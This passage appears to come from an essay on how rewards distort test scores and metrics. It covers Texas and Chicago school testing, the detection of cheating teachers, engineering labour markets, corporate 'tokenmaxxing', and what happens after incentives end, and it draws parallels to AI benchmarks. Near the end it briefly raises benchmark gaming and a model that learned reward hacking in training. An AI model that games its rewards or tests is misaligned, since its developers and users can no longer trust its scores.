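In Texas, pupils had to pass a state test called TAAS to graduate, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. Each year the state published the questions and wrote a new test that closely resembled the old one.

Klein and colleagues compared the scores of successive groups of pupils on TAAS and NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on TAAS, depending on racial group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the rest of the country. For white pupils, who had the smallest TAAS gain, the formula above gives inflation of 0.18, more than half of that gain.

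The mathematics results are more favorable to Texas. Its fourth graders' NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, much more than scores did nationally, though TAAS scores rose even more. In eighth grade, the state's NAEP gain was only slightly larger than the national one.

The two tests also showed opposite trends in racial inequality. On NAEP, the reading gap between white and black fourth graders was a full standard deviation in 1998 and had grown slightly. On TAAS, it was about half that size and shrinking. One possible reason for the difference is that schools with many poor and minority pupils did more test preparation. TAAS may also have been too easy for some pupils, since a group already near the maximum score cannot improve much while others catch up.

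Klein and colleagues also gave three other science and mathematics tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. The schools' average scores on the three tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with each other, but only −0.07 to 0.21 with their TAAS averages. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no relationship. Among individual pupils, the correlations with TAAS were higher, at 0.42 to 0.53.

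TAAS scores could therefore still help to tell strong pupils from weak ones, but they were almost useless for comparing these schools. Uneven preparation could produce this pattern if some schools prepared much harder than others, since a school's preparation raises the scores of all its pupils. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues declined to generalise from them.

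The paper appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. It seemed to contradict another team at the same research organisation, RAND, which had praised Texas's NAEP results. The findings are partly compatible, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the conflict as direct. The earlier team compared states after adjusting for their pupils' backgrounds and found that Texas did well. Klein and colleagues found that NAEP results did not confirm the size of the gains on TAAS.

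### What changed in Chicago's classrooms

In 1996–97, Chicago attached consequences to a commercial multiple-choice test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached the national average in reading, and its staff could lose their jobs if it did not improve. Pupils in grades three, six and eight had to reach a minimum score to move up a grade. In the first year, the city put 71 elementary schools on probation and held back about 20 percent of third graders.

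Jacob used pupil records from 1993 to 1996 to predict how later pupils would have scored without the policy, taking account of their backgrounds, earlier scores and existing trends. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.30 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.20 in reading. Scores in other large midwestern cities barely changed over the same years.

Chicago's pupils also took a state test that had no consequences under the city's policy. Their scores were rising before the policy and kept rising afterward, with no jump in grades three and six when it began. Eighth graders' scores did jump somewhat, and the published version of the study, Jacob (2005), limits the finding of no improvement to younger pupils.

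However, the state test was an imperfect audit. Newspapers had long compared schools by its results, and in 1995 the state began using it to put weak schools on a watch list. If teachers switched from preparing for the state test to preparing for the Iowa test, state test scores would become less inflated, which could have hidden a real improvement in skill.

Jacob could examine the source of the gains more closely because Chicago used an identical form of the Iowa test in 1994, 1996 and 1998. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic mathematics, such as arithmetic, and by 1.7 points on harder skills, such as estimation and word problems. The Iowa test contained more straightforward arithmetic than the state test, so the pattern suggests that teachers had adjusted their lessons to the Iowa test. Basic skills such as calculating with fractions are still useful, and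 whether the policy was worthwhile depends partly on how much one values them.

Reading gains were similar across types of question but larger towards the end of the test. Pupils improved by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the questions and 3.6 points on the first fifth, even after Jacob adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Pupils seem to have concentrated for longer because the result now mattered. Extra guessing explained at most 10 to 15 percent of the gains.

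Multitask theory predicts that teachers will neglect subjects that aren't rewarded. Mathematics and reading scores did rise two to four times as much as science and social studies scores. But science and social studies scores also rose, which suggests a shift in emphasis rather than an absolute decline. Schools also placed a larger share of pupils in special education, up from 11.6 to 13.9 percent, and many of these pupils' results were left out of the official figures. If schools gave children that label to protect their own ratings, Donald Campbell's warning about damage to the activity itself applies.

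### Pupils near the pass mark

Suppose a school's rating depends on how many pupils score at least 50. A teacher can improve the rating by raising one pupil's score from 48 to 51, but not by raising another's from 20 to 40, even though that is a bigger achievement.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for the effects of this incentive in Chicago. They compared fifth graders tested after a new accountability rule with earlier fifth graders who had similar third-grade scores. Scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest pupils, both after the city's 1996 policy and after No Child Left Behind. The two programmes had different pass marks, and the results suggest that teachers gave more attention to pupils near whichever mark applied.

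Jacob found a similar but weaker pattern. The mark for promotion was roughly the 20th percentile nationally, and pupils who had earlier scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates above or below that range. The school's overall performance mattered more. In sixth-grade mathematics, pupils in the lowest-scoring schools gained about 0.16 standard deviations more than similar pupils in the highest-scoring ones. Much of the response must therefore have been school-wide changes, such as a new timetable or curriculum, that help pupils whether or not they are near the pass mark.

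### How economists caught cheating teachers

Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers or administrators in Chicago who had altered pupils' answer sheets. They had every answer from more than 35,000 classrooms between 1993 and 1999, and they combined two signs of cheating. One is a large gain that disappears the next year, when the pupils have a different teacher. They measured it with

$$\text{SCORE} = r_t^2 + (1 - r_{t+1})^2,$$

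where $r_t$ is the classroom's rank for gains this year, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and $r_{t+1}$ is the same pupils' rank the next year. A class with ranks of 0.95 and then 0.05 gets about 1.8, while an average class gets 0.5. An excellent teacher's class, with ranks of 0.95 and then 0.5, gets about 1.15.

The other sign is a suspicious pattern of answers, such as half a class giving the same answers to six hard questions in a row. In honest classrooms the two signs are almost unrelated, so Jacob and Levitt took it as evidence of cheating when more classrooms showed both signs than chance would predict. They estimated that cheating occurred in 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classrooms a year, depending on how strictly they defined each sign. The true figure is probably higher, because their method caught less than 60 percent of simulated cases in which a teacher corrected six answers for half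 the class.

In 2002 the city let the researchers test the method by retesting 117 classrooms under supervision a few weeks after the official test. The table shows pupils' gains since the previous year, in the test's units.

| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, official test | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
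| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | – | 16.9 | – |

When retested under supervision, the suspected classrooms lost nearly all of their extra gains, while classrooms with equally large mathematics gains but no suspicious answers kept most of theirs. A large gain therefore did not prove cheating, and retesting could clear good teachers as well as expose dishonest ones.

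Incentives also affected cheating. In classrooms with scores one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points, and the promotion policy raised it by about 0.65. The overall rate was 1.1 percent. The rate did not rise in classrooms with average or better scores. But Jacob concluded that more cheating could explain only a tiny part of Chicago's gains after 1996. Lawful preparation and greater effort raised scores far more.

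### Gains that showed up elsewhere

If rewards produced only score inflation, they would not raise scores on NAEP. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob tested this for No Child Left Behind in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011). Some states had accountability systems before the law, so it changed less for them. Dee and Jacob compared how far NAEP scores moved from their earlier trends in those states and in states new to accountability. For example, if scores rose 5 points above trend in the states new to accountability and 2 points in the others, the estimated effect of the law would be 3 points.

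In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, Dee and Jacob (2010) estimate that by 2007 the law had raised fourth graders' average mathematics score by 0.23 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 59th percentile, and is close to the effect of small classes on third graders' reading in a Tennessee experiment. Both the weakest and the strongest fourth graders improved, while in eighth grade the mathematics gains were mainly among low achievers. Overall, the gains were concentrated among younger pupils, particularly disadvantaged ones. Dee and Jacob found no improvement in reading.

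Unlike the teacher bonuses in Kenya, the policy was not assigned at random, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups of states would otherwise have stayed on their earlier trends. But score inflation on state tests cannot easily explain a gain on NAEP, so the gain is good evidence that accountability improved students' mathematics.

Jacob suggests that mathematics often responds more than reading to school policies because children learn much of their reading at home. Test design may also contribute, since simulations based on exams from six states indicate that schools usually had more to gain from test preparation in mathematics than in English. Koretz and colleagues had also found more score inflation in mathematics, so schools inflated scores most in the subject where they produced the most real learning.

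Pupils' outcomes after school are another way to check gains in test scores. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s, the period of the "Texas miracle". Schools in danger of the lowest rating raised their pupils' test scores. Those pupils were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25.

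By contrast, pupils at schools competing for a higher rating gained nothing on average in the long run, and low-scoring pupils at these schools ended up with much less education and lower earnings. These schools could improve their rating by moving weak pupils into special education, where their scores did not count, whereas schools facing the lowest rating had more reason to teach them. The same state test therefore helped some low-scoring pupils and harmed others, depending on which rating their school was trying to reach.

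### How far pupils resemble models

Developers, like schools, prepare for tests with predictable formats and content. Pupils studied by Koretz and colleagues did as well on new questions in the usual format as on the official ones, but worse when the format changed. Newer language models likewise outscored older ones on multiple-choice questions, but lost most of that lead when researchers removed the lettered options. An audit that only used new questions in the old format would therefore miss much of the score inflation in both cases. A better audit would also change the format, and perhaps the organisation that writes the questions.

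Public rankings create similar pressures. In the Texas sample, TAAS was nearly useless for comparing schools, though it still helped to distinguish pupils. One possible reason is that some schools prepared their pupils more than others. A leaderboard compares developers' products, so it could become misleading in the same way if some developers prepare much harder than others. The order of image-recognition models hardly changed on new ImageNet photographs, however, so this doesn't always happen.

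Models are easier to audit than pupils in some ways. Chicago could retest only 117 classrooms, and the children might have remembered the first test or found the second boring. Researchers can run the same model on thousands of tests, starting afresh each time, and compare it directly with last year's model if that is still available. They can also use tune-before-test, which has no equivalent in schools.

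Inflation is also harder to control in AI because a model's training data can contain an entire benchmark, sometimes by accident, whereas a teacher with a stolen exam can drill a class on only some of its answers. We therefore can't infer much about how common contamination is from how rarely Chicago's teachers cheated.

Developers also have more control over what the public sees. Texas and Chicago decided which test counted and published the results, so a school that wanted to improve its figures had to change its teaching, its pupils' answers or which pupils counted. A developer can leave a poor result out of its announcement or choose a different benchmark. An AI version of NAEP would need an independent organisation to choose the models and tasks and publish every result. Choosing the tasks would be harder than it is for NAEP, because experts can roughly agree on what a fourth grader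 should know, but nobody has a comparable list of what a general-purpose model should be able to do.

The size of score inflation in schools also can't be applied to AI. Fourth graders in Texas improved in reading by about 0.15 standard deviations in four years, so even modest inflation could account for most of a gain on the state test. AI systems have improved much faster, so the same amount of inflation would be a smaller share of their gains, though it could still rank the wrong model first when the top scores are close.

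## What do engineering workforces show about skills that money and metrics reward?

Higher pay draws people into engineering, but training takes years, so new engineers may arrive after demand has changed. Metrics have a faster effect because they change how current engineers work, though not always for the better. In 2026, employees at several large technology companies ran AI tools on pointless tasks because their employers tracked how much they used AI. Headcounts and usage figures both rose with the rewards, but neither was a good measure of the skill employers needed.

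### Why engineers arrive late

A student who chooses engineering because of this year's salaries will not graduate for about four years. The economist Richard Freeman studied this delay in *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976), which covers the American market from 1948 to 1972.

The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* uses the founding of NASA in 1958 to explain the process. Employers suddenly want more engineers but cannot train them at once, so pay jumps and employers complain of a shortage. The high pay attracts students. When they graduate, there are more engineers than employers will hire at that pay, so pay drops and people talk of a glut. Fewer students then enrol, and four years later pay rises again.

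Suppose that 100,000 engineers earn $60,000 each. Let $L$ be the number of engineers in thousands and $W$ their pay in thousands of dollars. Employers pay less when engineers are plentiful, and higher pay brings in more engineers four years later:

$$W = 160 - L, \qquad L_{\text{next}} = 70 + \tfrac{1}{2}W.$$

A space programme then makes employers willing to pay $24,000 more for any given number of engineers, so that $W = 184 - L$.

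| Years after the programme starts | Engineers | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $84,000 |
| 4 | 112,000 | $72,000 |
| 8 | 106,000 | $78,000 |
| 12 | 109,000 | $75,000 |

The market eventually settles at 108,000 engineers earning $76,000. Each error is half the size of the last and in the opposite direction. If students responded more than twice as strongly to pay, the swings would grow. Even in the "glut" of year 4, engineers earn more than they did before the programme.

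Employers can shorten the cycle by hiring from abroad. The National Academies estimate that skilled-worker visas, which the United States expanded in 1990, cut the delay to about a year.

### Do students look ahead?

In the simple cobweb model, students assume that today's pay will last. In Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen's model, the number who enter engineering depends on the pay they expect over a career and on prospects in other professions. If engineering schools are already full, new students expect more competition at graduation, so fewer enrol.

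The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an early version of the work, which tried several assumptions about what students expect. The results favoured the assumption that students look ahead, which makes the supply of engineers less volatile than in the cobweb model. If the students in the example above had predicted the outcome perfectly, the workforce would have gone straight to 108,000 after four years. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) describes enrolment as "remarkably sensitive to career prospects in engineering".

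This doesn't prove that students forecast well, because Freeman's model also followed enrolment closely when a Virginia Tech thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), extended it to 1986. Research spending and starting salaries relative to other graduates' earnings were important in both periods. Both theories hold that rewards attract students and that the response takes years, but they differ on how far the market overshoots.

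Counting graduates can also overstate how many people go on to work as engineers. According to the workforce researcher Hal Salzman, in ASEE Prism's *Boom or Bubble*, about 60 to 70 percent of engineering graduates get an engineering job in a typical year, and only 52 percent did in 2009. Average skill can fall even as headcount rises, because employers may hire less capable engineers or give some of the work to technicians when engineers are scarce.

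### How much of the money buys more research?

When a government spends more on research and the number of researchers is slow to change, some of the money raises their pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage data to measure this effect. Most research spending goes on salaries, and federal spending raised them significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not see this increase, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column about the study. This difference makes it less likely that engineers' pay was rising for some unrelated reason.

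Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If a standard estimate credits a programme with 100 additional projects, the true number would be between 67 and 77. Private companies also have to pay the higher salaries, so they may do less research of their own.

Goolsbee treats the supply of researchers as slow to respond, while Ryoo and Rosen find that the supply of engineers responds strongly. Both can be right over different periods. In the worked example, the space programme raises pay by 40 percent and adds no engineers in year 0, but it has added 8,000 by the end.

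### Apollo's staff and its launches

The Apollo programme was one of the largest engineering build-ups in peacetime. Roger Launius's NASA history *Apollo: A Retrospective Analysis* (1994) reports that the programme's contractor workforce grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966.

The decline began well before the first landing. NASA's annual spending peaked at $5.9 billion in 1966 and had fallen to $3.4 billion by 1972. By the time Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, contractors had cut roughly half the jobs.

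Headcount and launches moved in opposite directions. NASA launched no crewed Apollo missions in 1965, when its contractors' workforce was largest, and four in 1969. The headcount reflected how much NASA was spending on design and construction, and it included everyone on the contracts, not just engineers. The launches reflected work that many of those people had finished years earlier. By 1969 the teams that could have designed the next rocket were already breaking up, even though the launches made American space engineering look as if it was growing.

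Judging the workforce by launches could also make it look weaker than it was. No American astronaut went into space between July 1975 and April 1981, but NASA still had more than 20,000 employees, many of whom were developing the space shuttle.

### Lost skills at Flamanville

France built nuclear reactors quickly after the 1973 oil crisis, connecting 58 to the grid between 1977 and 1999. But construction of the last one, Civaux 2, had begun in 1991, and the state-controlled electricity company EDF did not start another in France until Flamanville 3 in 2007. An engineer who was 45 when work started at Civaux 2 would have been 61 by then.

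EDF had planned to build the Flamanville 3 reactor in about four and a half years for €3.3 billion. By 2019 the estimate had reached €12.4 billion, and the nuclear regulator had ordered EDF to repair eight faulty welds that were very hard to reach. *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (2019), a report that former car executive Jean-Martin Folz wrote at EDF's request, describes a general loss of skills among EDF and its suppliers, including in welding. The reactor joined the grid in December 2024.

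Lost skills were only one cause of the delay. Folz also criticised the unrealistic first estimate, the weak management and the decision to start building before the design was far enough advanced. How much each contributed is unknown. Two reactors of the same design at Taishan in China entered service in 2018 and 2019, although work on them had started later than at Flamanville. Chinese companies had been building reactors steadily, but they could also learn from the problems at Flamanville. The comparison therefore supports Folz's view of the skills problem but can't separate the effect of skills from other causes.

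In the 1980s, France paid for skill in both building and running reactors, but in the years before Flamanville it paid only for skill in running them. EDF's operators stayed in practice at that job, which is different from construction. The size of the reactor fleet and the number of people running it would not have revealed the decline in construction skills, because the fleet was evidence of what builders could do in the 1980s and 1990s.

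### Practising for the coding interview

Metrics can shape what engineers learn before they start a job. Many software companies test applicants with short algorithm puzzles, such as finding the longest stretch of text with no repeated letter. The applicant often has less than an hour and must explain the solution while an interviewer watches.

Many employers ask similar interview questions, so applicants can practise for all of them at once. The website LeetCode offers thousands of puzzles, and subscribers can see which companies have recently asked each one. Other businesses sell books, courses and mock interviews. Practising puzzles is the human equivalent of training a model on the test task. It teaches some useful computer science, but little about finding a fault in a large program that somebody else wrote. Engineers with jobs also spend evenings on puzzles when they want to change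 employer.

Mahnaz Behroozi and colleagues (2020) tested another weakness of these interviews in *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?* They randomly assigned 48 computer science students to solve a problem on a whiteboard, either in front of an interviewer or alone. Those with an interviewer performed less than half as well and showed more signs of stress.

The students in the ordinary interview had to explain their thinking aloud as well as work in front of an observer. Some jobs require that kind of explanation, so the lower score may partly reflect weakness in a relevant skill. The study also didn't follow the students into work, so it cannot show which kind of interview better predicts who will be a good engineer. It does show that a puzzle score can depend heavily on the conditions of the test. Someone who practises mock interviews may improve by getting used to an audience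 without becoming better at programming.

### From lines of code to tokens

Managers have long looked for a simple count of engineers' output. In 1982, managers at Apple asked programmers to fill in a form each week reporting how many lines of code they had written. Andy Hertzfeld, who worked there, recalls in *-2000 Lines Of Code* that Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics software, making it almost six times faster and about 2,000 lines shorter. Atkinson wrote "-2000" on the form. A few weeks later, the managers stopped asking him to fill it in.

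Counting lines of code rewards long programs, which are often harder to maintain. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory, this is a reward for one task that makes another harder. Counting the tokens that an engineer's AI tools use is an even less direct measure of useful work, because a line of code is at least part of a product, while tokens are an input that the company has to buy. An engineer who needs ten attempts to get a working answer from an AI model uses more tokens than an engineer who needs one.

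By early 2026 many companies were tracking employees' token use to encourage them to use AI. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes an internal Meta ranking called "Claudeonomics" that covered more than 85,000 staff and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days employees used more than 60 trillion tokens. The top user's 281 billion was about 400 times the average and would have cost more than $1.4 million at public prices. The ranking was one employee's project and carried no official reward. But Meta had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, so they had a reason to be seen using AI.

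The practice of inflating these counts became known as tokenmaxxing. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports how people did it:

- A Microsoft engineer asked AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, and got the answers ten times more slowly. The same engineer had AI build prototypes and then threw them away.
- At Salesforce, where a tracking tool showed a minimum expected spend of $170, engineers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising.
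- At Meta, engineers described the work of the top-ranked users as wasteful and blamed some service outages on careless AI-generated code.

The Microsoft engineer was new and worried about job security, and wanted only to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI. In 404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated*, one Amazon employee described cheating after managers complained of too little AI use. Fear of a low usage count can therefore distort work even without a prize for first place.

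These accounts come from a few mostly anonymous employees, so nobody can tell from them what share of the tokens was wasted. Some of the extra use probably helped people learn new tools. One Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted more AI use because records of real work could help train its next coding model, though Meta has not confirmed this. If the engineer was right, the ranking may have served its purpose even when the code was useless.

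Shopify, which built one of the earliest token rankings in 2025, seems to have had less trouble. Its head of engineering asked the heaviest users what they were doing, and the company cut off access when someone's spending suddenly jumped. These checks made it embarrassing to waste tokens. Shopify later renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. However, this favourable account comes mainly from the company's head of engineering.

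### After the rankings closed

The Claudeonomics ranking went offline two days after the press reported on it. Meta said the employee who ran it had decided to take it down. The company kept a separate official dashboard for software engineers, and The Information reported the end of token counts in their evaluations only in September, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*.

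Amazon closed its ranking, Kirorank, on May 29, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. Employees had been setting AI agents to work on meaningless tasks. Amazon said it closed the ranking because it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Both explanations could be true, since a ranking can lead people to try a tool and then to use it wastefully.

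Companies then began to limit their AI spending. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T, Meta and Walmart also imposed limits, and Microsoft later set budgets for its engineers. By October, Meta and Microsoft were trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*.

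None of these companies has published measures of useful work from before and after the change. The caps also came so soon afterward that a fall in token use would not show how much of the earlier use the rankings had caused. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reports that costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity, which is a reason to doubt the value of the extra tokens but does not measure the rankings' effect.

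*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces a memo that Amazon published to its engineers in October. The memo calls measures such as token use and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and warns against using them as targets. It also says they "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and that engineers and managers may still use them with care.

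The correlation is plausible but doesn't show that using more tokens leads to better work. Strong teams may have adopted AI sooner. If Amazon judges output partly by counting code changes, AI could also raise that count without improving the products. And a correlation measured when few people inflated their token use may weaken once careers depend on token use, as Goodhart warned.

Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that Amazon advises managers to find out why teams at the 10th percentile of AI use are not using it effectively, and to check whether those at the 90th are delivering more. This advice is more useful than the count itself because it treats an unusual count as a reason to look at the work. Yet Amazon has also set a target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week. Developers can meet that target honestly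 more easily than they can reach the top of a ranking, since one useful task a week is enough, but one useless task would also count.

### What carries over to AI development

AI developers respond to rewards much as students and engineers do. They build models with the skills that raise benchmark scores or that customers pay for, and the skills they neglect may be missing when somebody needs them. A high score can also reflect less ability than it seems to. For example, project maintainers would have rejected some of the solutions that passed SWE-bench. Similarly, France's large reactor fleet was poor evidence that the country could build another reactor.

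AI developers also depend on specialists who take many years to train, such as doctors and physicists, to write difficult problems and build practice environments. If developers compete for the same few experts, part of their spending will raise fees instead of producing more training material, as Goolsbee found with research funding. Revenue at suppliers such as Mercor is growing fast, but the supply of material may therefore be growing more slowly.

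A benchmark is usually a better target than a token count, because a model has to answer correctly to score well, while an engineer can use a billion tokens without producing anything. Tokenmaxxing is therefore an extreme example of how metrics distort behavior, and it would be wrong to assume that pursuing benchmark scores is as wasteful.

The biggest difference between models and engineers is that developers can copy a model. Each engineer must spend years learning to weld a reactor pipe, but once one model can do a task, its developer can run thousands of copies the same day, limited only by computing power. A four-year cobweb therefore cannot arise in the supply of that skill. A saved model also keeps its skills, while engineers retire and forget, so a developer can bring back an old skill in a way that EDF could not.

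Copying spreads weaknesses just as quickly. The hundreds of thousands of people who worked on Apollo had different training and could catch each other's mistakes. A thousand copies of one model have the same gaps, and if the model learned reward hacking in training, every copy has learned it too.

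## What happens when the incentive is withdrawn?

When a reward for a score ends, the skill behind the score may persist or decay. The score can also fall because the skill never improved. After teacher bonuses ended in Kenya, scores on the bonus formula returned to normal within a year, mostly because fewer pupils sat the exams. British doctors recorded giving patients far less advice once payments for it stopped, but they also ordered fewer blood tests, so their care had changed, not just their record-keeping. An AI model keeps its skills after release, but its developer has to build them again in the next model and may no longer have a reason to.

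### Telling the three outcomes apart

A skill persists if people learned it well enough to keep it, or if they are still rewarded for it in some other way. It decays if keeping it up takes continued effort that people made only for the reward. For example, a clinic that pays a clerk to phone patients about overdue checks will probably do fewer checks once it lets the clerk go. If pupils gained points only by learning how to guess, their scores will fall when teachers stop those lessons, even though the pupils know as much as before.

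The rewarded score falls both when a skill decays and when the skill never improved. Giving an audit test before, during and after the reward period can distinguish the two cases.

| What happened | Rewarded score after the reward ends | Audit score during the reward | Audit score after the reward ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill persisted | Stays up | Rises | Stays up |
| The skill decayed | Falls | Rises | Falls |
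| The gain was never in the skill | Falls | Does not rise | Does not change |

Researchers also need a comparison group, because scores can change for reasons other than the withdrawn incentive. Few studies meet all these requirements. Koretz and colleagues found lower scores on the old test after schools stopped preparing for it, but without an earlier audit test they could not tell whether skill had declined.

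### Bonuses for Kenyan teachers

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a randomised trial in 100 primary schools in western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered prizes to the teachers of 50 randomly selected schools if their pupils did well on the district's exams. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary, and 24 of the 50 schools could win each year.

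The charity did not want schools to keep weak pupils away from the exams, so its formula counted every pupil enrolled at the start. Absent pupils got 15 points out of 100 in six subjects, less than they could expect from guessing, and zero in English. The charity also gave its own exam, which had no effect on the prizes.

The table shows the difference between the bonus schools and the other 50. Scores are in standard deviations.

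| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000, after the bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the bonus formula | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.03 |
| Pupils taking the district exam (percentage points) | +6.4 | +7.0 | −0.5 |
| District exam score of those who took it | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Score on the charity's exam | +0.05 | −0.02 | – |

Glewwe and colleagues split the 1999 gain on the formula, $\Delta F$, into a part from attendance and a part from better answers:

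$$\Delta F \approx \frac{\bar{T} - 12.9}{\sigma}\,\Delta p + \frac{p}{\sigma}\,\Delta \bar{T}$$

Here $p$ is the share of pupils who took the exam (0.59), $\bar{T}$ is their average score (38) and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation (12.2). An absent pupil received 12.9 points on average across the seven subjects, so each extra pupil who sat the exam and scored 38 added about 25 points. Higher attendance raised scores by 0.144 standard deviations and better answers by 0.080, so almost two thirds of the gain came from attendance. Dropout rates did not change. When the bonuses ended, exam attendance returned to normal and most of the gain disappeared, although no pupil had lost any skill.

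The rest of the gain seems to come at least partly from test-specific preparation. Headmasters in the bonus schools reported more preparation sessions in 1999, but teachers did not come to school more often or set more homework. The bonus schools also had no advantage on the charity's 1999 exam, which was mostly fill-in-the-blank, whereas the district exams were mostly multiple choice. But the estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the results on the two exams was not statistically significant.

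It is also unclear whether pupils kept what they had learned. The gain on the district exam shrank from 0.14 to 0.08 after the bonuses ended, but the second figure is so uncertain that pupils may have kept all of the gain or none of it. The teachers also knew the programme was temporary, and Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent one might have given teachers more reason to invest in lasting learning.

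### Did doctors do less, or only write less down?

In 2004 Britain's National Health Service began paying family doctors' practices for meeting targets, such as checking the blood pressure of patients with heart disease. At first these payments made up 20 to 25 percent of a practice's income. In 2014 the health service stopped paying for many of the targets.

*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of 2,819 English general practices to compare 12 measures that lost their payments with six that kept them. In the first year, performance fell on all 12 and changed little on the six. The table combines these first-year results with the three-year results that *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* (Isles, 2018) reports for the same study.

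| Measure that lost its payment | Change after one year (points) | Change after three years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure | −62.3 | −71.6 |
| Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid | −12.1 | −9.2 |
| Controlled cholesterol in patients with heart disease | −10.7 | −10.1 |

Advice appears in the records only if a doctor enters it, so many doctors may have kept giving advice without recording it. Laboratory results enter the records automatically, so the fall in thyroid tests means doctors did order fewer of them. Martin Roland, one of the researchers, drew the same distinction and advised caution about the largest falls.

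The cholesterol figure is harder to interpret. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 30 studies, points out that the payment scheme counted patients with no recent result as missing the target. If doctors test fewer patients, the share with "controlled" cholesterol falls even if nobody's cholesterol has changed.

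### Screening at Kaiser Permanente

The American health care organisation Kaiser Permanente rewarded its medical facilities, not individual doctors, for meeting screening targets. Lester, Schmittdiel and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of removing financial incentives from clinical quality indicators*, followed 35 of these facilities in northern California. The table shows the percentage of eligible patients who were up to date with screening.

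| Type of screening | First rewarded year studied | Last year before the reward ended | Last year without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 84.9 (1999) | 88.1 (2003) | 80.5 (2007) |
| Cervical cancer | 77.4 (1999) | 78.0 (2000) | 74.3 (2005) |

Lester and colleagues counted visits to eye departments and smear tests recorded in the laboratory's database, so doctors could not have lowered the rates just by writing less down. When Kaiser restored the reward for cervical screening in 2006, the rate began to rise again. A quick recovery suggests that staff still knew how to reach patients but had been putting less effort into it. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (Matias, Jacobs and Aragón, 2024) found the same pattern in Britain, where checks on people with serious mental illness changed immediately when payments ended and again when they returned.

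Kaiser also stopped sending facilities reminder lists for eye screening when it ended that reward, which probably explains part of the fall. It kept its reminders for cervical screening, and that rate fell more slowly. Kaiser had moved the money to other targets, so staff had a reason to shift their attention to those. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in these years may also have contributed.

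An Australian trial shows that a fall in performance after an incentive ends can mislead without a comparison group. Hocking, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of removing financial incentives and/or audit and feedback*, randomly chose which clinics would lose a payment of 5 to 8 Australian dollars for each young patient tested for chlamydia. The share of young patients tested fell from 20.2 to 11.7 percent in the clinics that lost the payment, but it also fell from 20.6 to 14.3 percent in those that kept it. After adjustment, losing the payment lowered testing by only 0.9 percentage points, a difference not distinguishable from zero. Ending the regular reports that showed doctors their own testing rates lowered it more, by 2.6 points. The payments were small, so this result may not apply to rewards as large as the British ones.

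### When performance held up

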